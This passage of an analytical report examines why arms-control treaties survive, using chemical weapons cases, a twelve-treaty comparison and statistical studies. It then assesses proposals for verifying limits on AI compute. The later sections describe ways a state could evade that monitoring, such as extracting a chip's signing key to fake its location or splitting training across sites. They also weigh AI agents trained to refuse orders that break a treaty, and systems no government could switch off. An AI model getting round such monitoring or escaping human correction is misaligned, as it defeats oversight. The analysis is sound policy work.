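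Germany (2026) told the Council that the poisoning showed that Russia had a second undeclared weapons programme, besides Novichok. Russia replied in writing to the five governments' request within eight days, and the Council's chairman passed on the reply in OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The Council decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning that it kept the subject on its agenda.

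FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained in February that members had only issued statements, requested clarification and kept Russia out of the Council's leadership. It urged them to seek a formal investigation. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, doubted that a challenge inspection would achieve much. He told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the epibatidine and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The same problem applies to any poison that kills in tiny doses, and better inspection rules would do little to solve it.

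Detection is easier in Ukraine because the chemicals land on enemy soldiers. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, partly because it can drive soldiers out of their trenches into gunfire. OPCW teams sent at Ukraine's request reported the tear gas CS in grenades and soil from the front in 2024 and 2025. The United States also accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) told the Council that Russia was still using toxic chemicals and tear gas as weapons.

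The teams in Ukraine had no mandate to say who had thrown the grenades. The team that names perpetrators works only on Syria. That November, members were still debating whether the OPCW should name perpetrators everywhere, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

So far the members' main penalty has been to deny Russia the Council seat it had held since 1997. In 2023 Russia won 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, and in 2025 it won 51, according to TASS. On 24 November 2026 it won 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, failing for the fourth year in a row, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Russia's ambassador complained that a bloc of states with shared military and political interests now holds more than a third of the Council, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

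Members could try to suspend Russia's vote, as they suspended Syria's, but they might fail. Suspension takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 46 governments that backed Russia for a seat also opposed its suspension, 92 others would have to vote in favour, and only 87 voted to suspend Syria. Anything stronger, such as UN sanctions, would have to pass the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

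### Why the violators stay

The convention may have lasted because verification works and because most members do not want chemical weapons. The second reason is plainly right. Only eight of 193 members declared a stockpile, and the others had nothing to give up. Some of the governments most likely to want chemical weapons never joined, including those of Egypt and North Korea. Israel signed but has not ratified.

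The evidence that verification itself changed anyone's behaviour is weaker. India is the most promising case. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons. Five years later, as a new member of the convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes, which it then destroyed under inspection. It may have feared that inspectors would expose a false declaration, but it may also have decided that the weapons were no longer worth keeping, especially as it was about to test nuclear ones.

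The convention may instead have lasted in law because violators lose little by staying in. Keith Payne makes a general version of this argument in his foreword to Dodge's study, writing that Washington's reluctance to act on violations "may prolong an agreement and process, but it betrays the integrity of both".

The compliance condition shows why the penalty for a violation is small. It assumes that a response ends the treaty, so the violator loses the whole yearly benefit, *b*. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't sensibly respond that way. France will not start making nerve gas because Syria used some, so Syria still benefits from French restraint. Suppose a violator loses 0.1 a year if it loses its vote, but would lose 1 a year if the treaty ended. With δ at 0.9 and detection and response both certain, the total loss falls from 9 to 0.9. If the penalty comes after seven years,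 as Syria's did, the loss is about 0.5. Both losses are smaller than the gain from cheating in the earlier examples, which was 3.

Air strikes, expulsions and sanctions were heavier penalties, but governments imposed them for using chemical weapons, so a violator could not have escaped them by leaving the convention. Syria and Russia both had good reason to remain members while violating it. Leaving would have made matters worse for Assad, who had joined to avoid being bombed. If Russia left, it would seem to admit the charges and would lose a forum where it can contest them.

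The second reading therefore fits Syria and Russia much better, while the first fits most other members. Together they explain why the convention could stay in force and its inspectors could keep working while two members were accused of breaking its most basic rule.

A treaty can still be useful when violators remain members. The convention has no procedure for expelling a member, and Syria never withdrew, so the new Syrian government inherited every obligation Assad had accepted. When inspectors returned in March 2025, they already had a legal right to be there and a list of unanswered questions.

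## Across many treaties, does stronger verification go with longer life?

Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START gave inspectors strong rights, but the convention has been in force for 29 years and New START ended after 15. Four more agreements can be added to the comparison, and they range from a treaty with no verification to one with thousands of inspections.

### Two treaties without inspectors

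The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has almost as many members as the NPT but no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it.

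The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but no member left the treaty over it.

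From 1995 the members negotiated a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a cheater but might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The transparency–security trade-off was severe here because the same small laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It lets them visit one another's bases on the Moon, but no such bases exist, and it gives them no right to inspect a satellite before launch. For decades members gave up little by complying, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and a missile on the ground is cheaper and easier to control. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denies. If the accusation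 is right, the gain from cheating, *g*, has risen after more than half a century close to zero.

### A sensor network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and, since it revoked its ratification in 2023, Russia. The treaty's organisation has nevertheless built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations, which pick up tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments built most of the stations after they had signed the treaty, although Tim Fist credited the stations with making a ban negotiable.

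Verification was a prominent objection when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Senators also doubted that the country could maintain its warheads without testing them. The monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

No signatory openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1996 and 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials now allege China carried out a secret test in 2020, and that Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Engineers designed the treaty's monitoring network to detect explosions of about a kiloton anywhere in the world. It often detects much smaller ones, but it could miss a test equivalent to a few tonnes of explosive.

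### Counting tanks in Europe

In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, with a ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each alliance. By the end of 1995 the treaty's members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. They exchanged detailed data every year and carried out thousands of inspections.

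The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect, and several Pact members later joined NATO. An adapted treaty signed in 1999 would have replaced the limits for each alliance with limits for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Inspectors could still count tanks during this dispute, but in December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left that November, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

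### Twelve agreements side by side

Adding these four agreements to the earlier cases, and listing the three SALT-era agreements separately, gives twelve:

| Agreement | Verification | In force | Limits observed | Inspections or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Since 1975 | No, by the Soviet Union | Never began |
| Outer Space Treaty | Almost none | Since 1967 | Apparently yes | Never began |
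| SALT I limits on missiles | Satellites and other national means | 1972–77 | Largely yes | Outlasted the treaty |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites and other national means | 1972–2002 | Mostly, except one Soviet radar | Outlasted the treaty |
| SALT II | National means and an agreed count | Never | Main limits, until 1986 | Outlasted the limits |
| Test ban treaty | Global sensors; inspections only once in force | Never | By signatories, with a disputed exception | Sensors still running |
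| NPT | Strong at declared sites | Since 1970 | By most members | Continuing, but mostly halted in Iran |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Strong | Since 1997 | By most members | Continuing |
| Open Skies | Strong for its purpose | Since 2002; United States and Russia have left | It set no limits on arms | Continuing among the rest |
| CFE | Strong | Since 1992; Russia has left, NATO has suspended it | Largely, until 2007 | Ended in Russia in 2007 |
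| INF Treaty | Strong until 2001, then national means | 1988–2019 | Until Russia's new missile | Inspections ended in 2001 |
| New START | Strong | 2011–26 | Yes, or very nearly | Inspections ended in 2020 |

The strength of a treaty's verification is a poor guide to whether it is still in force. The two treaties with the least verification are still in force, and so are the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have a great deal of it. The number of members is a better guide. The agreements between two governments have all ended, and CFE, which was between two alliances, has stopped working.

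This is partly because one departure ends a two-party treaty but hardly affects a treaty with 190 members. Suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of leaving every year. Within 17 years, half of two-party treaties would end, while a 190-member treaty would lose about 55 members and still be in force. Legal survival is therefore a poor way to compare inspection systems in treaties of such different sizes.

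The evidence for verification is slightly stronger when treaties are judged by whether countries kept to their limits. The largest secret violation in the table took place under a treaty with no inspectors, and Russia developed its banned missile after INF inspections had ended. But Syria kept chemical weapons for a decade while inspectors worked in the country, and INF inspections would probably have missed the new missile anyway. The article *Our WMD treaties are working* judges the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties effective but concedes that some have had more impact than others.

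### Studies of how governments design treaties

Statistical studies might find a pattern that a dozen cases can't show, but few measure how long arms treaties last. Sarah Kreps collected 48 arms-control agreements proposed since 1945. Her article *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018) describes a dilemma for governments writing such agreements. Fear of cheating gives them a reason to make the text strict and legally binding, but a strict text also restricts their own actions.

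In a University of Denver master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) studied the 29 agreements in Kreps's collection that entered into force. Budlong recorded which of four features each agreement had and looked for the combinations that went with long life, defined as more than 24 years. Seventeen of the agreements had no verification, and lack of verification tended to go with long life.

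That finding is fragile. Budlong gave satellites alone the same score as satellites plus inspectors, so the method could not detect any effect of stronger verification. Budlong also counted agreements too young to have reached 24 years as short-lived, and treated an agreement with a successor as still in force. The long-lived group includes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of exporters with no arms limits to inspect. Budlong acknowledges most of these problems and suggests only that an intermediate level of verification may be best.

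Andrew Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, examines whether verification is related to compliance, rather than to how long agreements last. Budlong reports that the risk of non-compliance was substantial both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most stringent kind, which allows challenge inspections. Inspectors who look harder find more violations, so the result for challenge inspections does not mean that they make states cheat.

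A treaty's duration can also be a choice. Barbara Koremenos and her colleagues, whose theory Budlong applies, treat international institutions as "rational, negotiated responses to the problems international actors face". Governments unsure of the future may choose a short term, as the two superpowers did when they gave SALT I's missile limits five years. In a study of longevity, that would count as a short life even though the agreement lasted its full term.

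States also withdraw from treaties outside arms control. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements of all kinds since 1945. His count leaves out two-party treaties, which make up most of the failures in the table above.

### A century of European agreements

The most useful newer study is Lippert's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025). It covers 19 agreements, or groups of agreements, between rivals in Europe since 1918. Lippert scored how much authority each one gave to a joint body, using nine features such as independent staff, the right to inspect and the power to enforce. He also gave each a success score of 0, 0.5 or 1, based mainly on how long it lasted and whether the parties went to war over its subject.

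Delegation was only weakly related to success, accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation (r² = 0.12). For example, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine gave outside monitors wide powers and failed, while the treaties that demilitarised Svalbard and the Åland Islands created no inspectorate and have lasted for a century.

Lippert's table also allows a rough test of inspection itself. Five of the eight agreements with inspections by a joint body were fully successful, compared with four of the other eleven. If inspection made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in four. Lippert counts the INF and CFE treaties as uninspected because governments, rather than a joint body, sent the inspectors. For this test, both belong in the inspected group. Moving them there changes the success rates to five in ten and four in nine, which almost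 eliminates the gap.

Involving an outside government made a much clearer difference. Eight of the nine agreements that did so were fully successful, compared with only one of the ten that did not. A guarantor may deter the parties from leaving. Guarantors may also be easier to find for a small demilitarised island than for a contest between great powers.

An earlier article, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024), used a different method on 22 cases and found that no single feature was necessary for success. In Lippert's online appendix, about half of the successful agreements delegated authority. Agreements that delegated authority still succeeded more often, with an average score of about 0.79 against 0.54 for the rest.

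### What the NPT changed

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's 2016 article on the NPT provides the strongest statistical evidence that an arms treaty restrains its members. Their results appear in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

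Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to join the NPT in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Among these matched countries, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members had a 1.14 per cent chance. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members and about 11 per cent of the members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point.

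The matching may not have removed every relevant difference, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that wish. The CSIS essay describes three kinds of member: governments that never wanted the bomb, those that wanted it but gave in to pressure or rewards, and those that joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. The treaty restrains only the last two, and nobody can reliably tell the three apart. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so it is reasonable evidence that membership matters.

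But NPT membership combines inspections with nuclear trade, a legal promise and the reassurance of similar promises from neighbours, so the study can't separate the effect of safeguards from the rest. It also measures whether states observe the limits, not whether the treaty stays in force.

### Why the best-inspected treaties can look the worst

If governments insist on intrusive monitoring mainly when they suspect the other side, as Vaynman argues, a raw comparison can make helpful inspections look harmful. Here is an invented example with 100 treaties, in which inspection improves the chance of lasting 30 years in both groups:

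| | Lasted without inspection | Lasted with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties between friendly states | 32 of 40 (80 per cent) | 9 of 10 (90 per cent) |
| Treaties between hostile states | 2 of 10 (20 per cent) | 16 of 40 (40 per cent) |
| All treaties | 34 of 50 (68 per cent) | 25 of 50 (50 per cent) |

Inspection doubles the survival rate of treaties between hostile states, but inspected treaties survive less often overall because most of them are between hostile states. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that inspection shortens treaties' lives. Budlong's result could arise this way.

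Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, because inspections usually threatened to reveal too much. Agreements that needed inspectors but could not safely have them were never signed. They are missing from every dataset of treaties in force, so those datasets can't show what better inspection technology might have achieved.

Selection can also make treaties look better than they are. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their agreements even without enforcement. They compared these scholars to a school-board member whose district's orchestras have lost most of their rehearsals but play no more wrong notes than others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras now choose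 easier music.

Downs and colleagues define **depth of cooperation** as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are more tempting to break. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. In the compliance condition, a deeper agreement raises both *g* and *b*, but beyond some point *g* rises faster.

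SALT was shallow by this standard. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Its limits were close to what both had planned, which helps explain why they could keep to them without inspectors or a treaty in force. The Outer Space Treaty looks shallow for the same reason.

The INF, CFE and START treaties required real destruction of weapons but didn't provide for enforcement, so they seem to contradict the argument that deep cuts need enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may have been shallower than they looked, because measuring them against earlier Soviet production assumes that the Soviet Union would have kept building while its political system was collapsing. The warning is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any deep treaty that states kept can be reclassified as shallow.

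Abram and Antonia Chayes, the best known of the scholars under criticism, argued that exposure can deter violations even without punishment, because a violation brings less benefit once others discover it. This is plausible for a surprise attack, which needs secrecy to succeed. The argument fits Russia's 9M729 missile poorly, because the missile was no less useful after the United States made it public.

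### What a few cases can still show

Among the twelve agreements, INF, CFE and New START show that strong verification does not guarantee a long life, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can stay in force without verification. But twelve agreements are too few to estimate how many years inspection adds on average. They are also not all independent cases, because five are bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow, and a single change in that relationship could affect several at once.

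Better evidence comes from the two cases in which inspections stopped for reasons unrelated to distrust. INF inspections ended in 2001, the date negotiators had set in 1987, and New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The INF Treaty lasted another 18 years, and the two governments extended New START less than a year after the last inspection. This suggests that losing inspectors does not quickly drive governments out of treaties. In each case, though, the governments still had satellites and detailed knowledge from years of earlier visits, and in 2020 they expected the inspectors to return.

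## What AI verification would change

No arms treaty has relied on AI inspectors, so past treaties show only which problems such inspectors would have to solve. Inspectors could use AI to check treaties on any subject, for example with software that counts missile launchers in satellite pictures. Checking treaties that limit AI itself, for example by sending people to count the chips in a data centre, raises different problems.

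### AI as the inspector

Satellites take far more pictures than analysts can study. In 2021 an American researcher searched commercial images by eye and found about 120 missile silos under construction in western China. Software trained on pictures of known silos could repeat that search over the whole country at every satellite pass.

Suppose the software divides a country into a million squares, ten of which contain a hidden launch site. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one empty square in every thousand. Analysts receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. They have about a thousand squares to study instead of a million, but no government could treat an alarm as proof. Software also cannot detect what is under a roof. When the IAEA noticed vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, it could not tell what they were carrying, and better image-analysis software would not have solved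 that problem.

Remote inspection would also rely on the host's cooperation. START I already let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open, where the requesting side's satellites could count them. A new treaty could make such requests frequent and random, with software comparing each count with the host's declaration within minutes. Sealed cameras could do the same job indoors if they digitally signed and dated their pictures, so that the host could not replay old footage. Better software would not stop a host from cutting the connection or covering the cameras, as North Korea did to the IAEA's cameras in 2002.

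The most ambitious idea is an inspector that sees everything and reports only a verdict. This idea predates modern AI. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed instruments that would examine a container of plutonium behind a barrier and show only a green or a red light, though no treaty ever used them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains that computers suit the task because programmers can write code that keeps and sends nothing beyond the agreed result, and both governments can read all of that code. A human inspector cannot forget a secret on demand. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration in which several organisations inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private.

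That argument works best for short, ordinary programs. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them to find out what the model will do. The parties to a treaty might therefore have to choose between a simple program that both sides can check and a capable AI that can judge complicated evidence but that neither side fully understands. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think an AI evaluator that both sides trusted would be very useful, but they say it depends on favourable developments in the technology.

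### Why a treaty on AI would count chips

A treaty limiting AI has to limit something that inspectors can find. Developers need data, algorithms and specialised chips, and only the chips are physical objects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check such a treaty. Some need only a state's own intelligence gathering, some require the inspected state to admit inspectors, and some depend on special hardware features.

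Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, each chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. A government that extracted the key could leave another device at the declared address to answer in the chip's place, and move the chip elsewhere.

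The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs, the computations that create AI models, if they used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research towards superintelligence, relying mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Violators would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

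That ban is strict. A good AI chip of 2023 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so it would need roughly 700,000 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a thousand such chips could do it in a month. Inspectors would be looking for something much smaller than the giant data centres visible from space.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips compute without learning the owner's secrets. Several research groups have converged on a similar design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing devices called network taps on every wire between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Combined with Harack's account of the later steps, the procedure would run as follows:

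1. The taps compute a **hash**, a short fingerprint, of all the data going in and out. Changing the data would change the fingerprint.
2. The auditor receives the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the auditor picks some jobs at random and asks to check them.
4. The owner delivers the data for those jobs to a secure computer, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
5. The computer runs the jobs again, to see whether they were what the owner declared.
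6. Only the result leaves the building.

If the owner has lied about 1 per cent of its jobs and the auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one lie.

The auditor must also show that no chips had time for undeclared work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its confirmed jobs account for 7 million, the 200,000 left over are too few for the banned run in the earlier calculation. But five such data centres would have a million spare chip-hours in total, and the run could be split among them. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

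One remedy is to let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange the huge volumes of data that a distributed training run requires. Another remedy is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

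Limits on what a model can do are harder to check than limits on its size. Inspectors would have to be sure that they were testing the model actually in use and that their tests measured the right thing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. They add that no comparable measurement can yet reveal that an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to treaties on dangerous abilities, but a weaker one to a cap on chips or computation, which inspectors can count.

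### Plan A and the calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, set out the most detailed scenario for such a treaty in *AI 2040*. It calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and delay superintelligence until 2040.

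Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the forecasters expect to trace 98.5 per cent of chips and think the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

The missing 1.5 per cent could matter a great deal or very little, depending on how the danger is judged. If the world had ten million of the chips in the earlier calculation, that would be 150,000 chips, which could in principle pass MIRI's limit in under five hours. But the forecasters judge hidden chips by whether they could produce a decisive advantage over the open projects, which they estimate would take more than a decade. Nitze judged hidden missiles the same way when he asked whether a violation was militarily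 significant. MIRI differs from the forecasters because it considers even a modest step towards superintelligence dangerous.

Plan A does not assume that good verification will make the agreement permanent. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran deal as warnings that such agreements fall apart, and concludes that governments should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a deal of this kind only a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that they know they face a gridlocked Congress and tension with China, but they still think it is worth recommending what would be good.

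The idea has gained support from the industry since then. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. These statements are evidence that some companies would accept a common limit, but they do not commit any government.

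### Could inspectors start now?

In August 2026 Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued that the technology was already good enough. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, talk to the staff, and have read-only access to their messages, code and computing records. The companies already log most of this for their own use. AI systems could search the logs for suspicious activity and pass it to a human.

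Choussat and Khoja answer three objections. On trade secrets, they say that spies can steal them anyway. On hidden projects, they say that so few factories make advanced chips that auditors could work out how many chips exist. And if a country later expelled the auditors, they say, its rival could still slow it down with export controls or by sabotaging its training runs.

Their first reply has some merit, because revealing a secret the other side already has does no harm. But their last reply undermines it. An auditor who knows how a laboratory's network and data centres work also knows how to sabotage them, and in Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspection for this reason. Choussat and Khoja also cite the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors saw covered cones on one missile at a time. The closer precedent for whole-lab inspection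 is the "anytime, anywhere" access the United States demanded in 1987 and abandoned soon after the Soviet Union agreed.

Others think better technology has to come first, at least for the most sensitive work. Harack believes confidential computing, a commercial technology that runs programs on data its operator can't read, could support verification of ordinary commercial models today. He would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China, and expects a complete system to take a few more years.

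That estimate is in line with a 2025 report from Oxford's AI governance initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. The published estimates of readiness compare as follows:

| Source | Possible now | Still needs work |
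|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling resources for a shared project | Rules for data-centre computing, within five years; rules for AI weapons, only to a limited extent even then |
| Scher and Thiergart | Human inspection of data centres | Most technical methods, which need years of research |
| Scher and colleagues | The whole draft agreement, technically | Political will |
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | Controlling the supply of new chips | Monitoring equipment, one to two years |
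| Choussat and Khoja | Auditors with full access to AI companies | Political will |
| Harack | Checks on commercial models | Checks that protect state secrets from great powers, a few years |

These estimates conflict less than the debate suggests. Inspectors with enough access could probably detect a large violation now. The technology still in development would let them do this while seeing less, which could make governments more willing to grant them access. Political will therefore depends partly on the technology, because a leader who refuses inspection of a whole lab might accept a sealed device on a cable.

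The devices are still prototypes. Amodo, which sells such equipment, is building a pilot on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test racks and publish the results. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps for Verifying AI Datacenter Use* lists open questions about splitting optical signals and manufacturing enough taps in time. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* focuses on equipment that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western authors, still called for more research and testing to identify arrangements that both governments would accept.

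Diplomacy has so far moved separately from this work. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Their agreement concerns AI in weapons, the area where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain weakest.

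### What better detection can and can't do

In the compliance condition, a state keeps a treaty if its gain from cheating, *g*, is no more than δ·p·r·(b − s)/(1 − δ). The best case for AI inspectors is that they could raise the chance of detection, *p*, and lower the security cost, *s*, at once. Human inspectors usually have to trade one for the other. With δ at 0.9 and the gain at 3, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

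| Inspection anywhere, at any time | p | s | r | b | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people, with many secrets nearby | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | below zero |
| By AI that reports only a verdict | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| The same, but a response comes one time in five | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| The same AI and a certain response, but the treaty has lost most of its value | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

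In the second row, the perfect inspector makes possible a treaty that no human inspectorate could have supported. This could matter for satellites, drones and other weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". In the last two rows, the same inspector fails to deter cheating because the response is too unlikely or the treaty is worth too little.

*p* may also decline over time for treaties on AI itself. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. If the number needed fell by two-thirds a year, a system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 after four years, and a violator could hide 120 chips in an ordinary office building. Advocates reply that a treaty could also slow research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes, and that it need not last forever if safety researchers use the time well. The first answer is weak, because inspectors would find it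 much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips. The second is more convincing, but it means accepting that the treaty would be temporary.

### Who would carry out the response?

AI raises *r*, the chance that detection brings a response, only if governments let machines start the response or commit themselves to act on what the machines detect. The 2015 Iran deal came close to the second option without any AI, since one government's complaint could bring back the old sanctions. The sanctions returned in 2025, and Iran did not start complying again.

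*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, imagines that states will soon use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of their military, economic and intelligence work. It proposes that developers train these agents to obey their government's instructions except where an action would break a designated treaty. The article calls this a "verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism", because the agents a state relied on would refuse to help it cheat.

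This would mainly reduce *g*. A government whose AI agents refused to design a forbidden missile would have to use people or other software, which would take longer. In the third row of the table, the expected loss is 1.6. If the agents' refusal halved the gain from cheating, from 3 to 1.5, even that unreliable response would be enough to deter cheating. *Treaty-Following AI* also allows for treaties that compel agents to act, and an agent with orders to impose sanctions after a violation would raise *r* directly.

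The government owns the computers, so it could retrain its agents, replace them, or keep a second set not trained to follow the treaty. It could also give notice and withdraw, leaving its agents with no treaty to follow. The best reply to this objection is that other states could monitor the data centres, using taps and repeated computations to confirm that only approved agents were running there. Tampering would then be an early violation in its own right. But other states would still have to respond to it, so monitoring would make the enforcement problem arise earlier without solving it.

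If instead no government could switch the agents off, a mistake would be very hard to correct. If an automatic system wrongly ended the treaty in 5 per cent of years, the treaty would have only an even chance of surviving 14 years. Even a state that always complied would expect less from the future, and the loss in the second row of the table would fall from 8.1 to about 5.3. Governments would also give up the right to withdraw, which Bowie thought they should keep. They could reduce the danger by requiring human approval for any response, but then *r* would again depend on humans.

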